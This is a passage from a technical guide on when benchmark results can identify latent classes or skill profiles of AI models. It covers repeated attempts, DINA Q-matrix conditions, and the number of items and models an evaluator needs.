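To prove that 2r − 2 items can be too few to identify r classes, Tahmasebi and colleagues construct pairs of accounts that predict the same data. They take 2r equally spaced pass probabilities and assign them alternately to the two accounts, with class proportions based on binomial coefficients. The previous section gave an example with three classes and four equal items. For four classes, the proportions are as follows.

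| Pass probability on every item | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/64 | |
| 1/7 | | 7/64 |
| 2/7 | 21/64 | |
| 3/7 | | 35/64 |
| 4/7 | 35/64 | |
| 5/7 | | 21/64 |
| 6/7 | 7/64 | |
| 1 | | 1/64 |

The two accounts give every response pattern on six items the same probability. For example, 6.26% of models pass all six under both accounts. The data therefore cannot show whether the population contains a class that never passes or a class that always does, even though all six items separate the classes and five items are enough to identify almost every set of four classes.

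The accounts agree because a class with pass probability $p$ passes any $t$ of the items with probability $p^t$. The difference between the two accounts' averages of $p^t$ is a sum with alternating signs and binomial weights, which is zero for every $t$ below 7. With a seventh identical item, the accounts differ slightly, since 4.811% of models would pass all seven under the first and 4.820% under the second.

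### Why variety reduces the number of items

The two rules differ greatly for large r, since one grows in proportion to r and the other in proportion to log r. Gordon and Schulman (2021) examine what causes this difference in *Hadamard Extensions and the Identification of Mixtures of Product Distributions*.

If one of the two large groups in Kruskal's theorem has t items, it has $2^t$ possible response patterns. If the items differ enough, the group can have rank r as soon as $2^t$ reaches r. If the items are identical, only the number of passes helps to distinguish the classes. That number has just t + 1 possible values, so the group needs at least r − 1 items.

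With eight classes, three items per group are enough if the first separates classes 1–4 from 5–8, the second splits each half, and the third splits each quarter. If the items are identical, each group needs seven. Adding the single item brings the totals to 7 and 15 items. A benchmark's items should therefore divide the classes in different ways. Rewording a problem or changing its numbers does not help if each class still passes it at the same rate as before, and 200 such variants are equivalent to 200 attempts at one item.

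A benchmark with too few separated items may still identify its classes. Gordon and Schulman prove that a group of items has rank r if, for every set of m classes, at least m − 1 of the items have pass probabilities that are not all equal within that set. Suppose five classes are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each item has one pass probability for the classes below some boundary and a higher one for those above it. No item is separated, because each has only two pass probabilities. But four items, one for each boundary between neighboring classes, meet the condition. Twelve items, three at each boundary, can form three such groups, each of rank 5. Their ranks sum to 15, more than the 12 that Kruskal's theorem requires. The result depends on which boundaries the items cover, so the analyst has to check where each item divides the classes.

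### Repeated attempts at one question

When each model attempts one question J times, the attempts are identical items. Their order carries no information, so the data consist of the shares of models with 0, 1, …, J passes. These shares sum to 1, so they provide J free numbers. With r classes, the unknowns are r pass probabilities and r − 1 free class proportions, so at least 2r − 1 attempts are necessary. The number of passes within a class is binomial, and *Mixtures of Experts Models* credits Henry Teicher with proving in 1961 that 2r − 1 attempts are also sufficient for such mixtures.

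Two attempts are therefore too few for two classes, a case that *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) also uses to illustrate the failure. The earlier example, in which half the models pass 75% of the time and half 25% of the time, had one rival after two attempts, but there are infinitely many. Two attempts reveal only the mean pass probability, which is 1/2, and its variance across models, which is 1/16. Any two classes with that mean and variance fit equally well. If $\pi$ is the proportion of the stronger class, their pass probabilities are

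$$p_{\text{strong}} = \frac12 + \frac14\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}, \qquad p_{\text{weak}} = \frac12 - \frac14\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}.$$

These are valid probabilities for every $\pi$ from 0.2 to 0.8. Setting $\pi = 0.2$ gives the earlier rival account. At $\pi = 0.8$, four fifths of the models pass 62.5% of the time and the rest never pass. A third attempt distinguishes all these accounts, as the next table shows for two of them.

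| Passes in three attempts | Half pass at 75%, half at 25% | One fifth always pass, the rest at 37.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 24.2% |

Repeating a question cannot distinguish classes that have the same probability of passing it. Suppose models fall into four classes, depending on whether they can do arithmetic and whether they can read tables. If a question requires only arithmetic, even a million attempts per model will reveal just two groups.

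Different items can replace repeated attempts at the same item. With r classes, Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2021), in *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions*, use 2r − 2 other separated items to calculate how often models would pass a given item twice, three times or more. For two classes, the variance of item 1's pass probability across models is $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{13}/\sigma_{23}$, where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of items i and j. If half the models pass item 1, and $\sigma_{12} = 0.075$, $\sigma_{13} = 0.05$ and $\sigma_{23} = 0.06$, the variance is 0.0625. The share of models that would pass item 1 twice is then $0.5^2 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$, or 31.25%, although no model has attempted it more than once.

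Recording more than a pass or a fail can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, prove that 2r − 1 attempts are enough to identify r classes for outcomes of any kind, and that 2r − 2 can fail. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that (2r − 1)/(k − 1) attempts, rounded up, are enough if every k of the classes' outcome distributions are linearly independent. Pass-fail outcomes allow only k = 2, so ten classes need 19 attempts. If the scorer records which of four answer options a model chose, k can be 4, and seven attempts are enough. But if the classes differ only in how often they are right and spread their errors over the wrong options in the same way, k is still 2 and recording the chosen option doesn't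 reduce the number of attempts.

### What repetition measures in AI models

Repeated testing is easier with AI models than with people, who may remember a question. An evaluator can start a new session for each attempt, with the same prompt and settings. Takayama and Shimizu point out that this makes approximately independent attempts easier to arrange but does not guarantee them.

Results vary between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

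Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, gave each of nine language models 40 attempts at every item. The items tested whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, follow constraints on their writing, and resist pressure to agree with a user. Wang and colleagues model the number of passes by model i on item j as binomial, with 40 trials and pass probability

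$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\beta_j$ the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, a continuous-ability model. When the true pass probability is 0.5, forty attempts estimate it with a standard error of about 0.08.

That precision helps an evaluator tell whether a tested model failed an item by chance or the Rasch model gave it the wrong pass probability, which a single unexpected fail cannot show. Wang and colleagues compared predicted and observed pass rates on items that a search procedure had selected as neither too easy nor too hard for a particular model. The typical error ranged from 0.14 to 0.34, too large for chance alone to explain. An evaluator could check a latent class model in the same way, because it predicts that all members of a class have the same pass probability on an item.

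Wang and colleagues had data from only nine models, with forty attempts per item. When they left out one model and refitted the rest, the median change in item difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what simulations from the fitted Rasch model produced. The difficulties still depended on which models were in the group, so the repeated attempts did not make up for the small number of models.

If members of a class have different pass probabilities, 2r − 1 attempts are too few. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found this problem when they used language models as judges. Seven models rated whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, giving each answer ten ratings under each of three prompts. The answers correspond to tested models, correct and incorrect answers to the two classes, and ratings to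 attempts. If all answers in a class had the same chance of acceptance, three ratings would identify the classes.

In fact, some correct answers were much easier to accept than others, so ratings of the same answer tended to agree even within a class. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings of the same answer within a class, n ratings provide as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

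independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81.

When a two-class model left out the correlation, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers did not contain the true rate in any of the 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set.

Zhang and Martinez instead let each answer have its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution around its class's average. This adds one parameter, the correlation, and raises the number of ratings needed from three to five. With only four, two solutions fit the data equally well over a region of the parameter space with nonzero volume. If the correlation is 1, every further rating repeats the first, and no number of ratings identifies the classes. On the 150 balanced answers, the new model's 95% intervals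 contained the true value about 90% of the time. AI models that differ in size and training are unlikely to have exactly equal pass probabilities on a question, so an evaluator looking for two classes from repeated attempts should plan for at least five attempts.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses a beta distribution to describe a different kind of variation, that of a single model's pass probability across questions. The paper bases the distribution on ten attempts at each question and uses it to predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

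For some multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can read the probability that a model assigns to the correct option instead of repeating the item. Takayama and Shimizu combine such probabilities with pass-fail results in one continuous-ability model. In their simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of item parameters more than adding models with pass-fail results. But some developers do not release these probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single answer probability that an evaluator can read before the reasoning begins.

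### Choosing between new items, repeats and more models

For a fixed number of runs, new items usually improve the precision of an average score more than repeats do. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variance of an agent's results into a between-task part, $\sigma_b^2$, and a within-task part, $\sigma_w^2$. With n randomly chosen tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is $(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/T)/n$, so repetition reduces only the within-task part. If $\sigma_b^2 = 0.15$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.10$, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.05 when spread over 100 tasks, but 0.084 when used for four attempts at each of 25 tasks.

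*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan was to use all the available items before rewording any prompts.

A few repeats are still useful, because disagreement between runs of the same task can't be measured from a single run. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, then use the disagreements to estimate the uncertainty in the score. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with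 a median reduction of 30.6%.

Claims about reliability require repeated attempts at the same item. In one setting of *Bank-World*, Gemini had a higher estimated chance than Grok of passing a task twice in a row, 24.4% against 16.4% on average. But Grok passed all eight attempts at one of the 25 tasks, while Gemini did not pass all eight at any task.

For identifying classes, the choice depends on what the existing data lack.

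| Choice | What it adds | What it cannot do | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add different items | New ways to distinguish the classes | Show how reliably a model passes each item | Fewer than 2r − 1 items are separated, or some classes have the same pass probabilities on all existing items |
| Repeat items | A more precise pass probability for each tested model on those items | Distinguish classes that pass those items at the same rate, or increase the number of models | Results vary between runs, or the claim is that a class always or never passes |
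| Add models | Better estimates of the class proportions and of each class's pass probabilities | Decide between accounts that give every response pattern the same probability | The items identify the classes, but few models have taken the test |

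## Checking item structure when the classes are skill profiles

An evaluator usually wants to describe the classes as well as detect them. If each item is tagged with the skills it requires, each class can be a skill profile, such as "has algebra but lacks code", and K skills allow $2^K$ profiles. Whether pass-fail results can determine the model's parameters depends on which skills the items require alone and which they require together. Hundreds of items can therefore be insufficient if they require the wrong combinations of skills, even though five well-chosen items can be enough.

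### The DINA model

Suppose a benchmark covers two attributes, algebra and code. Its Q-matrix has a row for each item and a column for each attribute, with a 1 wherever the item requires the attribute.

| Item | Algebra | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solve an equation | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Repair a faulty function | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Write a program that solves equations | 1 | 1 |

The Q-matrix leaves open how the skills combine. In the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), each item has just two pass probabilities. A tested model with all the required attributes fails item j only by a slip, which has probability $s_j$. Any other model passes it only by a guess, which has probability $g_j$. So for a profile c,

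$$p_{cj} = \begin{cases} 1-s_j & \text{if } c \text{ includes every attribute that item } j \text{ requires,}\\ g_j & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $1-s_j$ greater than $g_j$. If the slip rates of the three items are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 and the guess rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the four profiles have these pass probabilities:

| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
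| Algebra only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

On item 3, a model with algebra alone does no better than a model with neither skill. That is a strong assumption, and a later part of this section relaxes it.

A known Q-matrix also removes label swapping, as Xu (2016) points out in *Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models with Binary Responses*. The profiles with algebra do better on item 1, so an analyst cannot renumber the classes freely.

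For some items, any one of the tagged skills is enough. A model might find the roots of a polynomial either by algebra or by writing a short program. The DINO model describes such items, using "or" in place of "and". The two models mirror each other mathematically, so the conditions below apply to a test made up entirely of either kind of item.

### Why the earlier counts do not carry over

The guarantee for unrestricted classes needs 2r − 1 separated items. A DINA item has only two pass probabilities. With two or more attributes there are at least four profiles, so on each item at least two profiles share a pass probability. No item is then separated, and the guarantee does not apply.

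The smaller, logarithmic item count is enough for almost all parameter values, but a Q-matrix forces some classes to share pass probabilities, which can place all DINA parameters among the exceptions. With two attributes and ten items, four unrestricted classes have 40 free pass probabilities, while the DINA model has only 20 distinct ones. Xu therefore argues that restricted models need their own identifiability results.

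Item structure matters in practice. Five items are enough to identify almost every set of four unrestricted classes, but at least one ten-item DINA test with two attributes, and so also four classes, produces data that cannot determine the parameters, whatever their true values.

### Three conditions on the Q-matrix

The exact requirement for the DINA model is due to Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability of the DINA Model*. They assume that the Q-matrix is correct and that every one of the $2^K$ profiles occurs in the population. The model is then strictly identifiable if and only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

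- Each attribute has at least one item that requires it and nothing else.
- At least three items require each attribute.
- After the analyst sets aside one single-attribute item for each attribute, no two columns of the remaining Q-matrix are equal.

Removing item 2 from the example shows why single-attribute items matter. Without it, models with code only and models with neither skill have the same pass probabilities, 0.2 on item 1 and 0.05 on item 3, so the data depend on the shares of these two profiles only through their sum.

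The minimum of three items per attribute resembles the result for two unrestricted classes. An attribute such as algebra splits the population into a group that has it and a group that lacks it, and two items generally cannot determine both the relative sizes of the groups and their pass rates on each item.

The condition on columns is less obvious. Suppose a test has one algebra item, one code item and eight items that require both skills. Nine items require each skill, and each skill has an item of its own. But on the eight joint items, models with neither skill, only algebra or only code all have the same pass probabilities. These items distinguish models with both skills from the rest, which is enough to determine every slip rate, but only the algebra and code items can separate the other three profiles. For these three profiles together, those two items provide four numbers: their total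 share, the share that pass the algebra item, the share that pass the code item and the share that pass both. There are five unknowns (three class proportions and two guess rates), so infinitely many solutions fit.

A five-item test can do better:

| Item | Algebra | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Three items require algebra and three require code. Without items 1 and 2, the algebra column is 1, 1, 0 and the code column is 0, 1, 1. The columns differ, so the test meets all three conditions. The ten-item test fails because its two remaining columns are identical, each with eight 1s. Replacing one joint item with a second algebra item would fix this.

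Two skills can also duplicate each other in a larger set of items. One of Gu and Xu's examples has three attributes and seven items: one item for each attribute alone, two more for the third attribute alone, and two that require the first and second together. Each attribute is required by exactly three items, but the first two attributes have identical columns once the single-attribute items are removed.

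### Two fits with the same likelihood

Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 respondents taking the ten-item test, with every slip and guess rate set to 0.2. They found the maximum-likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed results most probable, and then solved the equations for another set of values that fits equally well. The fits are shown below, with the two attributes labeled algebra and code.

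| Parameter | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Share with neither skill | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Share with algebra only | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Share with code only | 29.9% | 40.2% |
| Share with both skills | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Guess rate, algebra item | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Guess rate, code item | 0.201 | 0.046 |

All the other parameters are the same, and both fits have a log-likelihood of −571,659.1708. In both fits, 55.9% of respondents pass the algebra item, 50.2% pass the code item and 24.5% pass both. The paper prints the first fit's two single-skill shares in the opposite order, but the fits agree only with the order shown here.

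An evaluator therefore could not tell whether more models have only the algebra skill or only the code skill. Conclusions about individual models would be even less reliable. If a model passes the algebra item and the code item but fails all eight joint items, the first fit gives it a 55% probability of having only algebra and a 41% probability of having only code. Under the second fit, these probabilities are 9% and 89%.

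The same thing happened in a sample of 200, where guess rates of 0.168 and 0.256 for the first item were equally likely. A larger sample therefore does not remove the ambiguity. In another simulation, Gu and Xu used a six-item, three-attribute test that met the conditions, and the mean squared error of the guess rates fell from 0.041 with 400 respondents to 0.008 with 2,000.

### The smallest number of items

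The three conditions also determine how short a DINA test can be. It needs K single-attribute items, one for each attribute. Suppose it has m others. Each attribute's column over these m items must contain at least two 1s, because the attribute needs three items in all and has one already. Of the $2^m$ possible columns, one has no 1s and m have exactly one, which leaves $2^m - m - 1$. The K attributes need different columns, so the smallest test has

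$$J = K + m, \quad \text{where } m \text{ is the smallest number with } 2^m - m - 1 \ge K.$$

For two attributes, m = 2 leaves only one usable column and m = 3 leaves four, so the test needs five items.

| Attributes (K) | Profiles | Other items (m) | Smallest test (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4 | 14 |
| 28 | 268 million | 6 | 34 |

*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) gives a simpler formula for the minimum number of items, $K + \lceil \log_2 K\rceil + 1$. It is correct for 8 and 28 attributes but not in general. For two attributes it gives four items, too few to meet the conditions, and for ten it gives 15, one more than necessary.

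The rule agrees with the parameter count for unrestricted classes, since substituting $r = 2^K$ and $J = K + m$ into $r(J+1) \le 2^J$ gives exactly $2^m - m - 1 \ge K$. Seven well-chosen items identify the 16 profiles of a four-attribute DINA model, but 16 unrestricted classes need an eighth item even though they satisfy the inequality with seven. A DINA test of any length can fail to identify the profiles if its items are badly chosen.

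The shortest tests would be hard to write. With ten attributes and 14 items, four of the items would each have to require six or seven attributes. A more practical design uses 2K items for K attributes, where K is at least three. It has one item for each attribute alone and K items that each require two neighboring attributes, with the last attribute paired with the first. Every attribute then appears in three items, all the remaining columns differ, and no item requires more than two attributes. This design needs 20 items for ten attributes and 56 for 28.

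### When some profiles do not occur

All of this assumes that every profile has a positive share of the population, which is doubtful for AI models. With ten skills, the population would have to include models with each of the 1,024 possible combinations, including models that have only the most advanced skill.

The guarantee can fail when profiles are missing. If every tested model has algebra, no model has to guess on an item that requires only algebra. That item's guess rate then has no effect on the data and cannot be estimated, however many results are collected. Similarly, if no model has both algebra and code, the data contain no information about the slip rate of an item that requires both. A benchmark could have both problems if all the tested models have the easy skills and none have the hard ones.

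Missing profiles can also make the task easier if the analyst knows which ones are missing. Suppose that algebra is a prerequisite for code, so that no model has code only. Two algebra items and three code items are then enough to identify the three remaining profiles, whereas the general rule would require three algebra items. The code items single out the models with both skills, and the results of those models determine the slip rates of the algebra items. Among the other models, the pass rates on the two algebra items and their covariance give three numbers, which are enough to solve for the two guess rates and the share of models with algebra. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) contains a general result of this kind for tests in which one attribute is a direct or indirect prerequisite for all the others.

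If the analyst does not know which profiles are missing, that must also be inferred from the data. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) defines the set of profiles as identifiable if no other set with the same number of profiles or fewer can produce the same data. Because this definition does not rule out larger sets that produce the same data, a finding that no model has code without algebra may rest partly on a preference for the smallest set of profiles that fits.

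### Skills without an item of their own

Under the DINA model, all skill profiles are distinguishable only if every skill has an item that tests it alone, even if the tested models never slip or guess. Many tests lack such an item for some of their skills. Some profiles then can't be told apart, and the data can determine at most the total share of each group of indistinguishable profiles. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) study these groups in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*.

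Gu and Xu (2018), in *Partial Identifiability of Restricted Latent Class Models*, ask when the data determine everything except the split within each group. They call a model partially identifiable if the data determine all slip rates, all guess rates and the total share of every group. Their example has three attributes, which could be algebra, code and tool use, and five items:

| Item | Algebra | Code | Tool use |
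|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No item requires only tool use, so a model whose only skill is tool use looks exactly like a model with no skills. The other six profiles remain distinct, so the items sort the eight profiles into seven groups.

The test is partially identifiable because it meets two conditions. First, for every item, there are two non-overlapping sets of other items that each cover all of its attributes. For item 1, one set is item 3 and the other is item 5. Second, identifying the guess rate of an item whose requirements do not contain those of any other item, such as item 1, requires a comparison that isolates its attribute. Items 3 and 4 provide this comparison for item 1 because their requirements differ only in algebra. Items 3 and 5 differ only in code, so they provide the comparison for item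 2.

An analyst can find the groups by listing every combination of attributes that one or more items jointly require, plus the empty combination. Each listed combination defines one group, and a profile belongs to the group for the largest combination it contains. In the example, the only listed combination contained in the profile with tool use alone is the empty one, so that profile falls into the group with no skills.

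Gu and Xu applied this theory to several educational tests:

| Test | Items | Attributes | Attributes with an item of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL reading, form A | 39 | 4 | 3 |
| TOEFL reading, form B | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| TIMSS 2003 mathematics, eighth grade | 43 | 12 | 3 |
| Fraction subtraction | 20 | 8 | 2 |

None of these tests can distinguish all its profiles under the DINA model, but all four are partially identifiable. On the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, no item requires only the skill of synthesizing and organizing information. The 16 profiles therefore merge into 14 distinguishable groups on form A and 12 on form B. On either form, the data do not determine how many examinees have only that skill and how many have none of the four. Specialists designed these Q-matrices for diagnosis, so a Q-matrix made by tagging the items of an existing AI benchmark is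 unlikely to have a better structure.

Mixing "and" items with "or" items can help distinguish skill profiles. If a benchmark includes problems that a model can solve by either algebra or code, models with only the code skill will do better on them than models with neither skill, so these two profiles are no longer indistinguishable. Gu and Xu give a six-item test of this kind that identifies all four profiles, even though no item requires the second attribute alone.

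### When partial mastery helps

DINA assigns the same pass probability to a model with nine of an item's ten required skills as to a model with none. More general skill models allow intermediate pass probabilities. On an item that requires algebra and code, for example, the pass probability might be 0.1 with neither skill, 0.4 with algebra only, 0.3 with code only and 0.9 with both.

These models have more parameters, and the known guarantees require more items. Xu proved strict identifiability for a broad family of skill models that includes the DINA model. For K attributes, the theorem requires two complete sets of single-attribute items, or 2K items. It also requires, for each attribute, a further item that test-takers with only that attribute pass at a different rate from those with none. One extra item could meet this condition for all attributes if it drew on every attribute and each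 one alone raised the pass probability. In the best case, 2K + 1 items are therefore enough, which is 21 for ten attributes.

The condition on further items involves pass probabilities, which an evaluator cannot determine from the skill tags. Lee and Gu note in *New Paradigm of Identifiable General-response Cognitive Diagnostic Models* that a third set of single-skill items, one per skill, always satisfies it. That design needs 3K items for K skills. They also extend the theory to results other than pass or fail, such as response times and counts.

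Generic identifiability is easier to achieve and does not require any single-attribute items. Gu and Xu prove it for general skill models under a matching condition in their work on partial identifiability. The test must contain two non-overlapping sets of K items, and within each set it must be possible to match every attribute to a different item that requires it. The remaining items must require each attribute at least once. Both TOEFL forms and the TIMSS test meet this condition. A related theorem covers the fraction test, where one of the attributes is required by only two items.

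These generic results do not apply to the DINA model, the special case of the general model in which partial mastery has no effect, because its parameters have zero volume in the general model's parameter space. Suppose all five items of a test require both algebra and code. The general model with two attributes is generically identifiable, up to renumbering the profiles that the Q-matrix treats alike. But if partial mastery does not help, the three profiles that lack at least one skill have identical pass probabilities on every item, and no amount of data can distinguish them. An evaluator who relies on the generic result must assume that partial mastery changes the pass rates by enough to detect.

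### Inferring the Q-matrix from the results

Skill tags are judgments, whether they come from experts or a language model, and some will be wrong. An analyst may prefer to estimate the Q-matrix from the results along with everything else. Gu and Xu (2018) prove that for the DINA model the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient for identifying the Q-matrix and the other parameters together, if the number of attributes is known and every profile occurs. Perfect data would then determine the Q-matrix up to the order of its columns, without requiring a longer test.

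Wrong tags are therefore detectable in principle, because if the true Q-matrix meets the conditions, no other Q-matrix with the same number of attributes can reproduce the data exactly. An evaluator could compare the tags with a Q-matrix estimated from the results. The estimate would show which items share a requirement, but not what the requirement is. For example, a column that an analyst names "algebra" might reflect the ability to follow long instructions.

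When the Q-matrix is known, a general skill model can be generically identifiable even if only two items require some attribute, but when it is unknown, at least three items must require each attribute.

### When two items per skill can be enough

Under the DINA model, two items for an attribute can also be enough for generic identifiability. A test with two algebra items and two code items, none of which requires both skills, fails the three-item condition, so the model is not strictly identifiable. Gu showed that the parameters for tests of this kind are still identifiable if the attributes are statistically dependent.

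When the two skills are correlated, a code item can serve as a third algebra item. Suppose 40% of models have both skills, 40% have neither, and 10% have each skill alone. A model with algebra then has code with probability 0.8, and a model without algebra has it with probability 0.2. If the code item has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, models with algebra pass it 76% of the time and models without algebra pass it 34% of the time. Among models with the same algebra status, the code item is independent of the two algebra items. The analyst therefore has three conditionally independent items that distinguish two classes, and can solve for the parameters as in the three-item calculation for unrestricted classes. If the skills were independent, both groups would pass the code item at the same rate, so it would give no information about algebra.

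With two attributes, independence means that the four profile shares satisfy

$$\pi_{00}\,\pi_{11} = \pi_{01}\,\pi_{10},$$

where the subscripts show whether a model has algebra and code. Exact equality is unlikely in practice, but being close to it also causes trouble. Gu and Xu drew 100 random sets of parameters for this four-item test and simulated up to 100,000 respondents for each. The estimation errors generally shrank toward zero as the sample grew, but much more slowly for the parameter sets closest to independence.

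An evaluator can check for dependence between skills without fitting the model. When the skills are independent, passing an algebra item is unrelated to passing a code item across the whole population. Gu turns this into a formal test of identifiability, based on the association between items that measure different skills.

AI models may well pass the dependence test, since a model that is strong in algebra is often strong in code. But the dependence is too strong if every model has either both skills or neither, because two of the four profiles then disappear. All four items then distinguish the same two classes, so the data can't show which items measure algebra and which measure code.

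The result requires both algebra items to test only algebra, at least when there are only two attributes. If the second one also requires code, infinitely many solutions lie arbitrarily close to the true parameters, and dependence does not help. If only one item requires algebra, the model is not even generically identifiable.

### Auditing a benchmark's skill tags

An evaluator can check a tagged benchmark before running any model on it. Gu and Xu have published code to check their conditions, but a spreadsheet is enough for a small set of tags.

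1. Decide what a tag means. The Q-matrix needs the skills that an item requires, whereas many tags describe its topic. Mark the items that a model could solve by more than one route, because the "and" rule does not describe them.
2. Build the Q-matrix and leave out items without tags, which have no effect on the result.
3. Look for an item that carries each tag alone. If some tag has none, list the merged groups and restrict any claims to those groups.
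4. Count the items that carry each tag. Fewer than three is a warning, and one is a failure.
5. Set aside one single-tag item per tag and compare the remaining columns. If two are equal, add an item that requires one of the two skills without the other.
6. Write down the profiles that probably do not occur among the tested models, such as advanced skills without basic ones. If there are any, use the conditions for restricted sets of profiles.
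7. If partial mastery probably helps, check the stronger requirements for general skill models.

Take a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items with three tags.

| Tags | Items |
|---|---|
| Algebra | 60 |
| Code | 40 |
| Code and tool use | 50 |
| Algebra, code and tool use | 50 |

A hundred items require tool use, but each also requires another skill. Under the DINA model, the benchmark therefore can't distinguish models with only tool use from those with no skills, or models with algebra and tool use from those with only algebra. It can separate the eight profiles into only six groups. If the evaluator adds one item that requires only tool use, the Q-matrix meets all three conditions, and perfect data would identify all eight profiles. But only that item would separate the merged profiles, so the evaluator should add several such items.

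## How many models must take the test

All the conditions so far assume perfect data, but an evaluator has results from only N models. Even if perfect data would determine the classes, estimating them may take more models than anyone will ever train. The N required depends mostly on how far apart the classes' pass probabilities are, how many classes there are, and how rare the rarest one is.

### Three items with finite data

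In the three-item solution for two classes, only the third central moment $\tau$ can distinguish unequal classes from equal ones. With class proportions of 0.3 and 0.7 and a difference of d between the pass probabilities on every item,

$$\tau = 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \times d^3 = 0.084\,d^3.$$

An analyst estimates $\tau$ by averaging a product of three differences over the $N$ tested models. When pass rates are near one half and the items are only weakly associated, this product has a variance of about ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64, so the average has a standard error of about $1/(8\sqrt{N})$. For $\tau$ to be five standard errors from zero, $N$ must be about $25/(64\tau^2)$.

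| Difference in pass probability (d) | Third moment ($\tau$) | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.018144 | 1,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.005376 | 13,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.000672 | 865,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000084 | 55 million |

The full variance gives similar figures. With pass probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the analyst needs 1,220 models if they know each item's overall pass rate in advance, and 960 if they estimate it from the same data. With 0.6 and 0.4, they need about 850,000 either way.

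Requiring five standard errors still leaves $\tau$ uncertain by 20%, so the 95% range for the smaller class's proportion runs from about 0.24 to 0.37 even if the covariances are known exactly. A better estimator would not help much, because the model has seven parameters and three items provide exactly seven free probabilities.

Suppose 1,000 models take the test and the true difference is 0.2. Every proportion of the stronger class from 3% to 96% is then compatible with the items' pass rates and covariances, and each implies a third moment within about one standard error of the true one, so the data would hardly limit the class sizes. It takes about 22,000 models just to show, at five standard errors, that two of these items are associated.

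Halving the difference d between the classes multiplies the number of models required by 64, because N grows as $1/d^6$. Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026) derive a general law for such growth in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*. They expand the distribution of the data in powers of a signal strength $\beta$. If the parameters can be told apart only from order m onward, estimating them to a fixed accuracy takes at least on the order of $\beta^{-2m}$ observations. In the three-item case, the signal is d and the class proportion first affects the distribution at order three, which gives the sixth power. The number required can be higher, since effects of different orders sometimes cancel.

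Some identified quantities are even harder to estimate. *Sharp minimax rates and adaptive estimation of latent proportions* (2026) analyzes a model for pairs of counts in which the hidden variable can have almost any distribution. Perfect data determine that distribution uniquely, but the best possible error for the quantity of interest shrinks only logarithmically as the sample grows. If an error is proportional to 1/log N, halving it requires squaring the sample size N.

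### More classes

The pairs of matching accounts built from identical items show how fast the required number of models, N, grows with the number of classes, r. The two four-class accounts, for example, agree on six items but differ slightly on seven. The next table is for an analyst who knows that one account in a pair is true and must decide which. It gives the N at which the difference between the accounts reaches five standard errors, using the fewest items that can distinguish them.

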